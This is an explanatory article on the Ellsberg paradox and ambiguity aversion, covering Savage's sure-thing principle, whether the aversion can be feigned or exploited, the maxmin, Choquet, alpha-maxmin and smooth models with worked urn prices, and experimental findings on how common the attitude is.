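# Ambiguity aversion after Ellsberg, and whether it can be feigned, used as an excuse or exploited

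## Ellsberg's bets and the questions they raise

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for a bet with known odds over a similar bet with unknown odds. Economists began studying it after 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described two sets of bets on which many reasonable people choose in a way that no assignment of probabilities can explain. This is now called the Ellsberg paradox. It also raises questions about motive, because a person can pretend to dislike unknown odds, use them to excuse a selfish choice, or sincerely dislike them and lose money to someone who exploits that dislike.

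The choices are paradoxical only under subjective expected utility, the theory of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage, like the philosopher Frank Ramsey before him, inferred people's beliefs from their bets. If someone would rather stake a $100 prize on one event than on another, they think the first event is more likely. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among bets satisfy a short list of postulates, an observer can work out from them a single probability for every event and a scale of utility for the outcomes, and the person will always prefer the bet with the higher average utility. The probabilities are personal, so two people at the same horse race may hold different ones, and neither needs any statistics. But anyone who satisfies the postulates must use the same probability for an event in every bet.

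### The two urns

Urn I holds 100 balls, each red or black, and the bettor knows nothing about the proportion. Urn II holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the bettor may check this. Each bet is on an urn and a colour, and it pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from that urn is that colour, and nothing otherwise.

People typically do not mind whether they bet on red or black within either urn. Ellsberg then asked whether they would rather bet on red from Urn I or Urn II, and then asked the same question about black. Most of those he questioned preferred Urn II both times, while a small minority preferred Urn I both times.

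Let *p* be the probability that a bettor in the majority assigns to red in Urn I, so black has probability 1 − *p*.

- The bettor prefers red from Urn II to red from Urn I, so 1/2 > *p*.
- The bettor prefers black from Urn II to black from Urn I, so 1/2 > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/2.

No number is both below and above one half. The minority's choices lead to the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed. Changing the prize or supposing that the bettor dislikes risk does not remove the contradiction, because each bet can end in only two ways, and anyone who prefers $100 to nothing should take whichever bet they think more likely to win.

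Total ignorance of an urn's contents may be unnatural and produce erratic answers, so Ellsberg also supposed that the bettor had first drawn a small sample from Urn I and found one red ball and one black, or two of each. People were then less reluctant to bet on Urn I, but would still pay much less for a bet on it than for one on Urn II. Many would even accept slightly worse odds to avoid Urn I, and still bet on red from Urn II when only 49% of its balls were red.

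### The single urn and the sure-thing principle

Ellsberg's other example uses only one urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The bettor chooses first between bets A and B, and then between C and D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
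| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People very often choose A over B and D over C. The bettor's probabilities of black and yellow, *b* and *y*, must add up to 2/3.

- A over B means 1/3 > *b*.
- D over C means *b* + *y* > 1/3 + *y*.
- Taking *y* from both sides of the second line leaves *b* > 1/3, which contradicts the first.

The step that removes *y* corresponds to one of Savage's postulates, the sure-thing principle. *The sure-thing principle*, an extract from his 1954 book, introduces the idea with a businessman considering buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. The formal postulate refers only to payoffs, not to knowledge. If two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, changing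 that shared amount must not change which bet a person prefers. Bets A and B both pay $0 on yellow. Raising that to $100 turns A into C and B into D, so anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D.

*How much ambiguity aversion?* (Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, 2012) gives the rationale for the sure-thing principle using a version of the same urn. If a yellow ball comes out, the choice within each pair makes no difference. If it does not, A is the same bet as C, and B the same as D. This makes the principle hard to resist, and Savage thought hardly any other rule of decision was so readily accepted. But it ignores how the yellow payoff changes what the bettor knows about the odds. Adding yellow to black turns an unknown chance of winning into exactly 2/3, while adding it to red turns a chance of exactly 1/3 into an unknown one. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi,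 2013) reports this as the widely accepted reason for the common choices, since in each pair people take the bet whose chance of winning they know. Simple fear of the worst outcome cannot be the reason, because the worst outcome of all four bets is $0.

The two-urn choices break the same principle, but showing this takes a longer argument. Ellsberg marked each ball with the number of its urn and imagined pouring all 200 into one container. Suppose the majority preferences stay the same after the pouring.

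1. The bettor prefers "red from Urn II" to "red from Urn I".
2. Both bets pay nothing on black balls from Urn II. Add the prize there to both. By the sure-thing principle, the bettor now prefers "any ball from Urn II" to "red from Urn I or black from Urn II".
3. "Any ball from Urn II" and "any ball from Urn I" each win on exactly 100 of the 200 balls, so the bettor is indifferent between them. Swap one for the other: the bettor prefers "any ball from Urn I" to "red from Urn I or black from Urn II".
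4. Both of these pay on red balls from Urn I. Take that prize away from both, and the bettor prefers "black from Urn I" to "black from Urn II".

The last line is the opposite of the majority's choice. The argument uses the sure-thing principle twice and, for the swap, the postulate that a person can rank all bets consistently. Someone who keeps the majority preferences has to give up either the principle or the postulate.

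### Mistake or considered choice

Savage defended the postulates as rules that people would want to follow once they had thought about them, so it matters whether people who break them change their minds on reflection. Ellsberg put the bets informally to colleagues and gave them time to think. Among the economists, Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the postulates, while Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, tended to break them and felt guilty about it. Savage himself, when Ellsberg last tested him, wanted to keep choices that violated the sure-thing principle. The responses of a few theorists are weak evidence of how common the attitude is in the population, but they are good evidence on the normative question, because these theorists understood exactly what they were rejecting.

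Ellsberg also wrote out how a defender of Savage might reply. A bettor's best estimate of the odds already includes the unfavourable mixtures of balls, weighted by the evidence, so giving them extra weight when choosing counts them twice. The cautious bettor answers that the estimate rests on very little evidence, and that when the stakes are high it is sensible to prefer an action whose prospects do not depend much on whether the estimate is right. Ellsberg himself chose this way. He did not find the cautious bettor's case uniquely compelling, and conversations with the economist Thomas Schelling had given him doubts, but he found the case against it no stronger. Theorists have since built formal rules that permit the common choices, but whether a rational person may follow such a rule is still disputed.

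### Risk, ambiguity, belief and attitude

Uncertainty is called risk when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as with Urn II, and ambiguity when some of them are unknown, as with Urn I. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. But he expected a bettor who did not know the mixture in an urn to act as if the colours were equally likely. In the same year John Maynard Keynes observed that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion but always adds to the "weight" of the argument for it, meaning the amount of evidence the probability is based on.

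For Ellsberg, ambiguity depends on the amount, type and reliability of a person's information, and on how far the sources agree. So someone with a thick file of conflicting expert reports can face more ambiguity than someone with a thin file of consistent ones. Ellsberg imagined an American who has never heard of cricket. This person would probably follow Savage's postulates when betting on which side will bat first, if a coin toss decides it, but might well not when asked to bet heavily on England to win the match.

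A person's belief interval is different from their ambiguity attitude. The belief interval is the range of probabilities that the person considers possible for an event. The statistician I. J. Good thought most subjective probabilities lie only within some such interval, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. For red in Urn I, the widest interval is 0 to 1, but a bettor who has drawn two red balls and two black ones may narrow it to, say, 1/5 to 4/5. The ambiguity attitude is how the person values a bet with unknown odds against a comparable one with known odds. Three people can share the interval from 1/5 to 4/5 while one pays less for a bet on Urn I than for one on Urn II (ambiguity averse), another pays the same (ambiguity neutral) and the third pays more (ambiguity seeking).

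Ellsberg drew this distinction when he called his typical subject conservative, not pessimistic. A pessimist believes that the urn probably holds few balls of the winning colour, while a conservative bettor doesn't believe this but chooses as though the bad mixtures were somewhat more likely than they seem. In *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007), the philosopher Katie Steele argues that representing a person's beliefs as a set of probabilities can make the Ellsberg choices rationally permissible, but doesn't explain, without some further element, why anyone should definitely prefer the known odds.

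A single choice cannot show whether someone is averse to ambiguity. A person who turns down a bet on red from Urn I may only think that the urn is short of red balls. Ellsberg therefore asked about black as well. An urn cannot be short of both colours, so that belief alone cannot explain turning down both bets, provided the bettor trusts that nobody changes the contents between the questions.

We can measure how much a person prefers one bet to another by comparing their certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a bet is the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the bet. Suppose that Anna's certainty equivalent is $45 for a bet on red from Urn II, and $35 for a bet on either red or black from Urn I. The Urn II bet pays $50 on average, so the $5 difference between that average and her certainty equivalent reflects her dislike of risk. The further $10 difference between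 the urns reflects her dislike of not knowing the odds. If her certainty equivalents for Urn I were instead $35 for red and $55 for black, the likelier explanation would be that she expects the urn to hold more black balls than red.

### Four situations behind the word "excuse"

Other people learn Anna's attitude only from what she says and does. When she turns down Urn I and mentions the unknown odds, an onlooker may suspect an excuse, but "excuse" could describe four different situations. Her refusal can look the same in all four, so each needs its own evidence.

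Suppose Anna has no aversion to ambiguity and would pay $45 for a ticket on red from Urn I, but feigns the aversion by telling the seller that unknown odds frighten her and offering $35. If she owned the ticket and really had the aversion, she would instead have a motive to hide it and hold out for a better price. To establish that people use this kind of excuse, a researcher has to show both that the lie would benefit the person telling it and that people tell it. Binmore and colleagues found an incentive to lie in their own experiment, but no evidence that subjects acted on it. They asked each subject a series of questions in which the later bets depended on the earlier answers, so an ambiguity-averse subject could sometimes gain by answering falsely to reach a better bet. A subject would first have had to learn which questions came next, and the researchers found no significant sign of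 such learning.

Anna may instead prefer Urn II because she has to answer for the result. If she loses her employer's money on Urn I, somebody will ask why she bet without knowing the odds, whereas a loss on Urn II can be put down to bad luck. She can choose Urn II for this reason without saying anything false, and she might not care which urn she used if she were alone. Experiments can test this explanation by comparing the same bets with and without an audience.

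A person can also weigh ambiguity in their own favour without lying. Suppose a winning bet on Urn I pays $100 to a charity, but Anna keeps $40 for herself if she declines the bet. She may treat the unknown odds as poor and keep the money, although she would have treated them as fair if both options had benefited charities. Her choice is then excuse-driven, and the only person it might deceive is Anna herself. Her refusal alone does not reveal the excuse, because someone sincerely averse to ambiguity would also value the bet less, even with no selfish motive. A researcher needs to compare how Anna values the same unknown odds when her own money is at stake and when it is not.

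Finally, Anna may be sincere while someone else profits. She owns the ticket on red from Urn I and values it at $35. A dealer who shares her dislike of risk but does not mind unknown odds values it at $45 and buys it for $36. Nobody has lied, and Anna is a dollar better off by her own valuation, so the dealer's gain does not prove harm. The case looks worse if the dealer knew what was in the urn and kept quiet to bring the price down. Showing that someone exploits an aversion requires evidence that the aversion is real and that the other side's gain comes from it, since better information or a stronger bargaining position could produce the same low price.

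## Formal models of ambiguity attitude

Since the 1980s, theorists have developed models of people who make Ellsberg's choices and stand by them. Machina and Siniscalchi survey about a dozen kinds. Four of the most widely used are maxmin expected utility, Choquet expected utility, alpha-maxmin and the smooth model. They are easiest to compare by using each to price the same ambiguous bet.

An urn holds 100 balls, of which 30 are red, 30 are black, and the other 40 are red or black in unknown proportion. A ticket on either colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn and nothing otherwise, so its chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.7. The bettor in this example is risk neutral and measures utility in dollars, so risk aversion doesn't affect the value of the tickets. A bettor who follows Savage's theory and sees no reason to favour either colour gives each a probability of 1/2 and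 values each ticket at $50. A bettor who values both tickets below $50 is ambiguity averse, and one who values both above $50 is ambiguity seeking.

The formulas need a little notation. A state is one way the world might turn out, here the colour of the ball. For a bet *f*, let *f*(*s*) be the payment in state *s*, *u* the utility of money, and *p*(*s*) the probability of *s*. The expected utility of the bet under the probabilities *p* is

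EU(*f*, *p*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)),

where Σ means adding up over all the states. For the ticket on red, this is 100 times the probability of red.

### Giving up the sure-thing principle

All four models keep Savage's postulate that a person can rank all bets consistently, but relax the sure-thing principle. As a result, a person who follows one of these models may change plans after news arrives. The models' differences are clearest in a framework that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963, in which a bet's prize can itself be a lottery with known odds, so bets can be mixed. In an equal mixture of *f* and *g*, a fair coin toss after the ball is drawn decides whether the bettor receives what *f* or *g* pays for that colour.

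The key axiom in this framework is independence, which requires that someone who prefers *f* to *g* also prefer a mixture of *f* with any third bet *h* to the same mixture of *g* with *h*. Independence implies the sure-thing principle, so Ellsberg's choices violate both. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, explain how, using the urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A typical bettor prefers a ticket on red to a ticket on black, but reverses that preference when each is mixed equally with a ticket on yellow. The mixture of black and yellow wins with probability exactly 1/3, however many of the 60 balls are black, while the mixture of red and yellow wins with a probability anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2. The yellow ticket hedges a bet on black, because fewer black balls mean more yellow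 ones, but it does not hedge a bet on red.

### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a paper that reached print in 1989, start from a bettor who has too little information to settle on one probability. This bettor keeps a whole set of them and judges each bet by the member of the set that makes it look worst:

*V*(*f*) = the minimum of EU(*f*, *p*) over all *p* in *C*.

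Here *V*(*f*) is the value of the bet and *C* is the set of probabilities. If *C* runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the worst case for the ticket on red is that red has probability 0.3, so the ticket is worth $30. For the ticket on black, the worst case is that red has probability 0.7, so this ticket is also worth $30. The as-if probability, meaning the single probability that would explain the choice on one bet, is therefore 0.3 for whichever colour the bettor holds.

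Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with two weaker axioms. Certainty independence requires independence only when the third bet *h* is constant, meaning it gives the same prize in every state. A constant prize cannot hedge anything, so it gives the bettor no reason to reverse a preference. The other axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that if a person is indifferent between two bets, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. In the urn with 100 balls, an equal mixture of the two tickets wins with probability 1/2 whichever colour comes out, so the maxmin bettor values the mixture at $50 but each ticket alone at only $30.

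They prove that a person's preferences satisfy these two axioms, together with consistent ranking, continuity and monotonicity, if and only if some utility function and some closed, convex set *C* reproduce those preferences through the formula. Closed and convex means that the set contains its end points and every average of its members. If the person is not indifferent among all bets, the set is unique.

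Maxmin cannot represent ambiguity-seeking. The bettor is ambiguity-averse if *C* contains more than one probability, and otherwise maximizes expected utility as in Savage's model. Modeling an ambiguity-seeking bettor requires reversing the uncertainty aversion axiom and replacing the minimum with a maximum, which makes the ticket worth $70 to that bettor.

### Choquet expected utility

Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, keeps one number for each event but drops the rule that the numbers for two mutually exclusive events must add up to the number for "one or the other". The function that assigns these numbers is called a capacity, written *v*. It is 0 for an impossible event and 1 for a certain one, and it never gives an event a higher number than another event that includes it. If a ball must be either red or black, a cautious bettor might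 have *v*(red) = 0.3 and *v*(black) = 0.3. Machina and Siniscalchi interpret the missing 0.4 as weight that the bettor does not know how to divide between the colours.

Calculating an average with weights that don't add up to 1 takes some care. Machina and Siniscalchi imagine a capacity of 1/2 for each of three colours, and a bet that pays 7, 8 or 9 depending on the colour. Multiplying each payoff by its own capacity and adding gives 12, which is more than the bet can ever pay. Schmeidler avoids this with an integral named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. Rank the payoffs from the best, *x*₁, to the worst, *x*ₙ, and let *E*ᵢ be the event in which the bet pays *x*ᵢ. Then

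*V*(*f*) = *v*(*E*₁) × *u*(*x*₁) + Σ [*v*(*E*₁ or … or *E*ᵢ) − *v*(*E*₁ or … or *E*ᵢ₋₁)] × *u*(*x*ᵢ),

where the sum runs from *i* = 2 to *n*. Each payoff gets as its weight the increase in capacity that comes from adding its event to all the better ones, so the weights always sum to 1. In the three-colour example the best payoff has weight 1/2, the other two share the remaining half, and the value falls between 8 and 8.5.

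When a ticket pays either $100 or nothing, the formula simplifies, and the ticket on red is worth *v*(red) × $100, or $30 if *v*(red) = 0.3. For Ellsberg's single urn, Machina and Siniscalchi give red a capacity of 1/3, black and yellow 1/6 each, red-or-yellow 1/2 and black-or-yellow 2/3. Bets A, B, C and D are then worth about $33, $17, $50 and $67, so the bettor prefers A to B and D to C, as most people do.

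Schmeidler replaces the independence axiom with comonotonic independence. Two bets are comonotonic if they never move in opposite directions, meaning that in no pair of states does one bet pay more in the first state and the other pay more in the second. Schmeidler requires independence only when all three bets are comonotonic with each other, because mixing them then offers no hedge. Tickets on red and black move in opposite directions, so independence need not hold for them. Gilboa derived the same kind of formula in Savage's framework, where no lottery comes with known odds.

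A Choquet bettor can have any attitude to ambiguity. If *v*(red) and *v*(black) are both 0.6, their sum exceeds 1, each ticket is worth $60, and the bettor is ambiguity seeking. The uncertainty aversion axiom holds exactly when the capacity is convex, that is, when *v*(*E* or *F*) + *v*(*E* and *F*) is at least *v*(*E*) + *v*(*F*) for every two events. A bettor with a convex capacity is also a maxmin bettor, whose set *C* contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least its capacity. If each colour has a capacity of 0.3, the probability of red in *C* ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. But some maxmin sets correspond to no capacity, so neither model contains the other.

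### Alpha-maxmin

Alpha-maxmin is a compromise between the worst and best cases, in the spirit of a rule for decisions under ignorance that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed:

*V*(*f*) = α × (the minimum of EU(*f*, *p*) over *C*) + (1 − α) × (the maximum of EU(*f*, *p*) over *C*).

The weight on the worst case, α, lies between 0 and 1. With the set from 0.3 to 0.7, the ticket is worth 30α + 70(1 − α) dollars. Its value is $30 when α = 1 (the maxmin case), $40 when α = 3/4, $50 when α = 1/2 and $60 when α = 1/4. This bettor is therefore ambiguity seeking when α is below 1/2.

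Some papers, including the working paper that introduced the smooth model, put α on the best case instead. Ghirardato and colleagues put it on the worst case, as do Machina and Siniscalchi. An α of 3/4 makes the ticket worth $40 if α is the weight on the worst case and $60 if it is the weight on the best, so readers have to check each paper's formula before comparing estimates.

Ghirardato and colleagues keep Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, including certainty independence, and drop only uncertainty aversion. They prove that every such preference fits a more general formula, in which the weight on the worst case can vary from bet to bet but is the same for any two bets that rank the probabilities in *C* in the same order. Alpha-maxmin is the special case in which the weight is constant, and it has proved difficult to axiomatize. The 2004 version of their paper proposed axioms for it, but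 Machina and Siniscalchi report a proof by Jürgen Eichberger and colleagues that those axioms can hold only when α is 0 or 1. A later axiomatization works for intermediate values, but only in a setting where the person faces an endless series of similar experiments.

### The smooth model

A maxmin bettor treats every probability in the set as possible and none as more plausible than another. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, published in 2005, let the bettor weigh them:

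*V*(*f*) = Σ μ(*p*) × φ(EU(*f*, *p*)),

where the sum runs over the probabilities the bettor considers possible. The weight μ(*p*) is how likely the bettor thinks it is that *p* is the right one. The function φ (phi) is increasing, and its curvature represents ambiguity attitude in the way that the curvature of *u* represents attitude to risk.

Suppose the bettor thinks the probability of red is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. The ticket's expected winnings are then either $30 or $70. Take φ(*x*) = −e^(−*kx*) with *k* = 0.05, where *k* measures how ambiguity averse the bettor is. Then φ(30) = −0.223 and φ(70) = −0.030, which average −0.127. A sure payment of $41.32 gives the same φ, so the bettor values the ticket at $41.32. If φ is a straight line, the value is $50. A φ that curves upwards makes the bettor ambiguity seeking, and with *x*², for example, the value is $53.85. With the original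 φ, the value falls towards $30 as *k* grows. Klibanoff and colleagues prove the general result that, with the set of possible probabilities held fixed, maxmin is the limit as ambiguity aversion grows without bound.

The averse bettor could have combined the two stages into a single probability of 0.5 (half of 0.3 plus half of 0.7) and valued the ticket at $50, but the model doesn't require this. Its axioms assume expected utility separately for lotteries with known odds and for bets on which probability is right, and let the person be more averse to risk in the second kind of bet. A further axiom links the two by treating any ordinary bet as a bet on the right probability. For each *p*, this bet pays the certainty equivalent the ordinary bet would have if *p* were known. The sure-thing principle then fails only where the person is unsure of the probabilities. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in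 *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later derived the formula from preferences over ordinary bets alone. Their main axiom is a weaker version of Savage's.

The table puts the prices together. All the bettors are neutral to risk, and all face the same urn.

| Model | Belief or capacity | Attitude | Value of the ticket on red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective expected utility | 0.5 | neutral | $50.00 |
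| Maxmin | 0.3 to 0.7 | worst case only | $30.00 |
| Choquet | *v*(red) = *v*(black) = 0.3 | averse, as part of *v* | $30.00 |
| Choquet | *v*(red) = *v*(black) = 0.6 | seeking, as part of *v* | $60.00 |
| Alpha-maxmin | 0.3 to 0.7 | α = 3/4 | $40.00 |
| Alpha-maxmin | 0.3 to 0.7 | α = 1/4 | $60.00 |
| Smooth | 0.3 or 0.7, equally likely | *k* = 0.01 | $48.01 |
| Smooth | 0.3 or 0.7, equally likely | *k* = 0.05 | $41.32 |
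| Smooth | 0.3 or 0.7, equally likely | *k* = 0.5 | $31.39 |
| Smooth | 0.3 or 0.7, equally likely | φ(*x*) = *x*² | $53.85 |

### Belief and caution in the set of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler give two interpretations of the maxmin set *C*, so it is not necessarily the person's belief interval. In one, *C* replaces the single probability that Savage's bettor holds. In the other, *C* is the list of distributions that a statistical problem leaves open, and the formula becomes the minimax rule that the statistician Abraham Wald recommended to experimenters who had no prior probability.

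Klibanoff and colleagues object that *C* mixes belief with attitude. Suppose one bettor values the ticket at $30 and another at $40. Maxmin fits the first with a set of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 and the second with a set from 0.4 to 0.6. The second bettor may know more about the urn, or may have the same information and be less cautious, but the formula is the same either way. This is a problem for an economist who wants to vary attitude alone. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of an employer and a worker who share the same information about how output depends on effort. To find how the best contract changes when the worker becomes more ambiguity averse, the economist would have to enlarge the worker's set, and maxmin does not show how to do this without also changing what the worker knows.

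Ellsberg's own proposal of 1961 makes the mixture visible. He suggested that a person forms a best estimate of the probabilities, keeps a range of others that still seem reasonable, and values a bet at

ρ × (expected utility at the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility in the range),

where ρ (rho) is the person's confidence in the estimate. With a best estimate of 0.5, a range from 0.3 to 0.7 and ρ = 1/2, the ticket is worth $40. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that this rule is a case of maxmin with a smaller set, which here runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The bettor thinks it quite possible that the probability of red is 0.35, yet 0.35 is outside the set that represents the bettor's choices.

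If *C* is pure belief, everyone with the same information has the same attitude toward ambiguity, and it is the most extreme one. Ghirardato and colleagues prove that, among the people in their model who share a given set, the maxmin bettor is the most ambiguity averse.

They also propose a way to recover the set from choices without assuming aversion. A person unambiguously prefers *f* to *g* if mixing both with any third bet never reverses the preference. There is then only one closed, convex set *C* such that *f* is unambiguously preferred to *g* exactly when *f* has at least as high an expected utility under every probability in *C*. They interpret the rest of the person's behaviour, measured by the weight on the worst case, as attitude. They describe *C* only as the ambiguity that a person's behaviour reveals. A bettor who knows that the odds are anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, but values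 every ticket as if they were 0.5, never violates independence, so the method assigns this bettor a single probability and no perceived ambiguity. The method also overstates perceived ambiguity for people who violate independence even when the odds are known, because it treats every violation as a response to ambiguity.

In alpha-maxmin, different pairs of *C* and α can produce the same choices, so the model separates belief (*C*) from attitude (α) less cleanly than it appears to. On any bet that depends on the colour drawn from the 100-ball urn, a bettor with α = 3/4 and a set from 0.3 to 0.7 behaves exactly like a maxmin bettor with a set from 0.4 to 0.6. Machina and Siniscalchi cite a similar example for Ellsberg's single urn. A bettor who allows for anything from 0 to 60 black balls, with α = 2/3, makes the same choices as a maxmin bettor who is sure that there are at least 20 black and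 20 yellow. So α measures attitude only if the belief interval is established independently of the choices, for instance by an experimenter who tells the subject what the urn may contain.

Klibanoff and colleagues also object that α-maxmin considers only a bet's worst and best expected utilities. They compare two bets under four possible probability distributions. The first has expected utilities of 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4, and the second has 1.6, 1.6, 3.4 and 3.4. Both bets have the same worst and best values, so an α-maxmin bettor is indifferent between them whatever α is. An ambiguity-averse bettor in the smooth model who thinks the four distributions equally likely prefers the first bet, because its expected utilities vary less. This preference seems closer to the caution Ellsberg described.

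The smooth model represents beliefs with μ and attitude toward ambiguity with φ. If a manager hears different forecasts from several experts, μ is how much she trusts each expert and φ reflects her dislike of their disagreement. Economists can then vary one while holding the other fixed. Klibanoff and colleagues do this for an investor dividing a dollar between a safe asset and an ambiguous one. With beliefs and risk aversion unchanged, raising the coefficient of ambiguity aversion from 0 to 20 increases the share in the safe asset from 13% to 34%, and raising it to 200 increases the share to 68%.

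The separation is clear in theory but harder to observe. To measure μ and φ directly, a researcher needs to see the person bet on which probability is right. This is easy with an urn, because someone can count the balls, but much harder with a war or a recession, where nobody ever learns the right probability. Klibanoff and colleagues concede that choices alone may not be enough in such cases. Machina and Siniscalchi add that when such bets are possible, the content of the urn is just another uncertain fact, and the formula describes a person who dislikes risk from one source more than risk from another. Whether to call that ambiguity aversion is partly a matter of definition. Still, the smooth model is the only one of the four that lets an economist describe two people with identical beliefs, one neutral to ambiguity and the other mildly averse, without relying on a set of probabilities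 whose meaning changes with the attitude.

### Kinked and smooth preferences

The models also differ on when a person will avoid ambiguity completely. Suppose the bettor can buy any number of tickets on the 100-ball urn, each paying $1 if its colour is drawn. A red ticket costs 45 cents and a black one 55 cents. With equal numbers of each, the bettor gets the same amount whichever colour is drawn, so the unknown odds don't matter. The bettor could then sell 9 black tickets for $4.95 and use the money to buy 11 red ones. The trade gains $11 if the ball is red and loses $9 if it is black.

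- If the probability of red is 0.3, the change loses $3 on average.
- If it is 0.7, the change gains $5 on average.

The maxmin bettor considers only the loss of $3 and refuses. Switching towards black instead is worse still. This bettor holds equal numbers at any price of red between 30 and 70 cents. An alpha-maxmin bettor with α = 3/4 also refuses, because three quarters of −3 plus one quarter of 5 is −1. That bettor holds equal numbers at any price of red between 40 and 60 cents.

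A bettor in the smooth model who thinks 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely expects an average gain of $1. The full switch may be too large for a very averse bettor, but a small enough fraction of it is always attractive, because any smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance. This bettor therefore holds equal numbers of red and black bets only at a price of 50 cents. At 45 cents, even an extremely averse bettor buys slightly more red than black.

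The names "kinked" and "smooth" come from the shape of indifference curves, which join the combinations of red and black tickets that a person finds equally good. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) place maxmin, Choquet and alpha-maxmin in the kinked group because these models' curves have a corner where the two holdings are equal. A corner can be the best choice over a wide range of prices, while a point on a smooth curve is best at only one price. An experimenter can therefore look for people who keep choosing equal holdings as prices change. Klibanoff and colleagues note that their formula also allows kinks if φ has one, but it doesn't need them to produce aversion.

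The models also differ in how ambiguity aversion changes with the size of the prize. If the prize of the original ticket falls from $100 to $1, the maxmin value falls in proportion, from $30 to 30 cents. The bettor in the smooth model with *k* = 0.05 values the $100 ticket at $41.32 but the $1 ticket at 49.9 cents, which is almost neutral. Given the choice of a ticket that wins with a known probability of 0.45, this bettor takes the known odds for a $100 prize, where they are worth $45, but the unknown odds for a $1 prize, where the known odds are worth only 45 cents. That violates another of Savage's postulates, which says that the event a person prefers to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. The three kinked models satisfy this postulate for simple win-or-lose tickets. They also imply that dislike of unknown odds is as strong, in proportion, over a few cents as over a month's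 pay, at least for someone neutral to risk.

### Bets that are better in every state

Like Savage's theory, all four models require monotonicity as well as consistent ranking. Monotonicity means that if one bet gives something at least as good as another in every state, the person must find it at least as good overall. A better payoff in every state raises expected utility whatever the probabilities, and so raises its minimum, its maximum and any increasing function of it. The Choquet model satisfies monotonicity because its weights are never negative. So a person who follows any of these models, however ambiguity averse, never refuses a bet that is better than the alternative in every state.

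Adding payoffs in only some states need not make a bet more attractive to a maxmin bettor. In Ellsberg's single-urn problem, a maxmin bettor who allows for anything from 0 to 60 yellow balls is indifferent between bet A, which pays $100 on red, and bet C, which pays $100 on red or yellow. The worst case for C is that there are no yellow balls, so the bettor values both bets at about $33.

Monotonicity rules out more choices when the prizes are lotteries. Suppose a coin tossed after the draw decides whether the holder gets the ticket on red or the ticket on black. This equal mixture gives a 50% chance of $100 whichever colour was drawn, so an alternative that gives a 49% chance after either colour is worse in both states. Someone who takes the alternative because the mixture still involves the ambiguous urn violates all four models, whatever the choice of *C*, *v*, α or φ. Experiments can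 test this directly. Dembo and colleagues use a related requirement, that people rank options consistently and prefer better chances, to set an upper limit on how well any kinked or smooth model in this family could fit a person's choices.

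## Urn experiments: how common the attitude is and what produces it

Ellsberg put his bets to colleagues informally, and researchers have since run hundreds of experiments modelled on them. Most offer a moderate chance of winning money, as Ellsberg did, and Binmore and colleagues put the usual share of subjects who choose the known odds at 60 to 70%. This figure can overstate how many subjects are averse to ambiguity, because those who are neutral still have to pick a bet, and if they pick at random, half of them pick the known odds. A result of 65% could therefore occur with only 30% of subjects averse and the other 70% neutral.

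*Ambiguity aversion is the exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) draws a fourfold pattern from Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen's 2015 survey of the experiments. People tend to avoid unknown odds when they face a moderate chance of a gain or a small chance of a loss, and to seek them when they face a small chance of a gain or a moderate chance of a loss. So a person might refuse to bet on Urn I but buy a raffle ticket without knowing how many have been sold. A one-in-ten chance of winning leaves plenty of room to hope that the real odds are better, while with an even chance people seem to worry more that they are worse.

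### Gains, losses and long shots

No earlier study had tested all four cases with the same payments and questions, so the pattern could have come from differences between experiments. Kocher and colleagues recruited 501 subjects, gave them €20 each, and assigned each to one of seven bets. Every bag held 100 chips, in two colours for a chance of 1/2 and in up to ten colours for a chance of 1/10. Subjects chose their own colour before they knew what the experiment was about. An assistant had filled the unknown bag by drawing chips blindly from a larger one, so the experimenters did not know the mixture either.

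Each subject first chose between the known bag and the unknown one. They then made a list of nine choices in which the unknown bag stayed the same while the known chance rose in steps, for example from 25% to 65%. The point where a subject switched shows which known chance they found as good as the unknown one. The table gives the results for the four bets that involved only a gain or only a loss.

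| Bet | Chose unknown odds, all subjects | Near neutral on the list | Chose unknown odds, without the near neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win €20, chance 1/2 | 38.9% | 62.9% | 15.4% |
| Lose €20, chance 1/2 | 47.9% | 77.5% | 64.7% |
| Win €20, chance 1/10 | 57.7% | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| Lose €20, chance 1/10 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 28.0% |

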